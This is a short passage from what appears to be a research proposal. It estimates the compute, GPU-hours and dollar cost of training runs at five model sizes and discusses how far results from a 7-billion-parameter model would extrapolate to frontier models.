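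Three runs at each of the five sizes, with 210 billion tokens per run, would take about 4.5 × 10²² operations. At the speed and price assumed earlier for frontier models, that is roughly 31,000 GPU-hours, or $63,000, plus the cost of labelling. A correct prediction for the 7-billion-parameter model would make it reasonable to extrapolate to somewhat larger models. It would be much weaker evidence about a frontier model, whose training can take more than 50,000 times as much computation as one 7-billion-parameter run.
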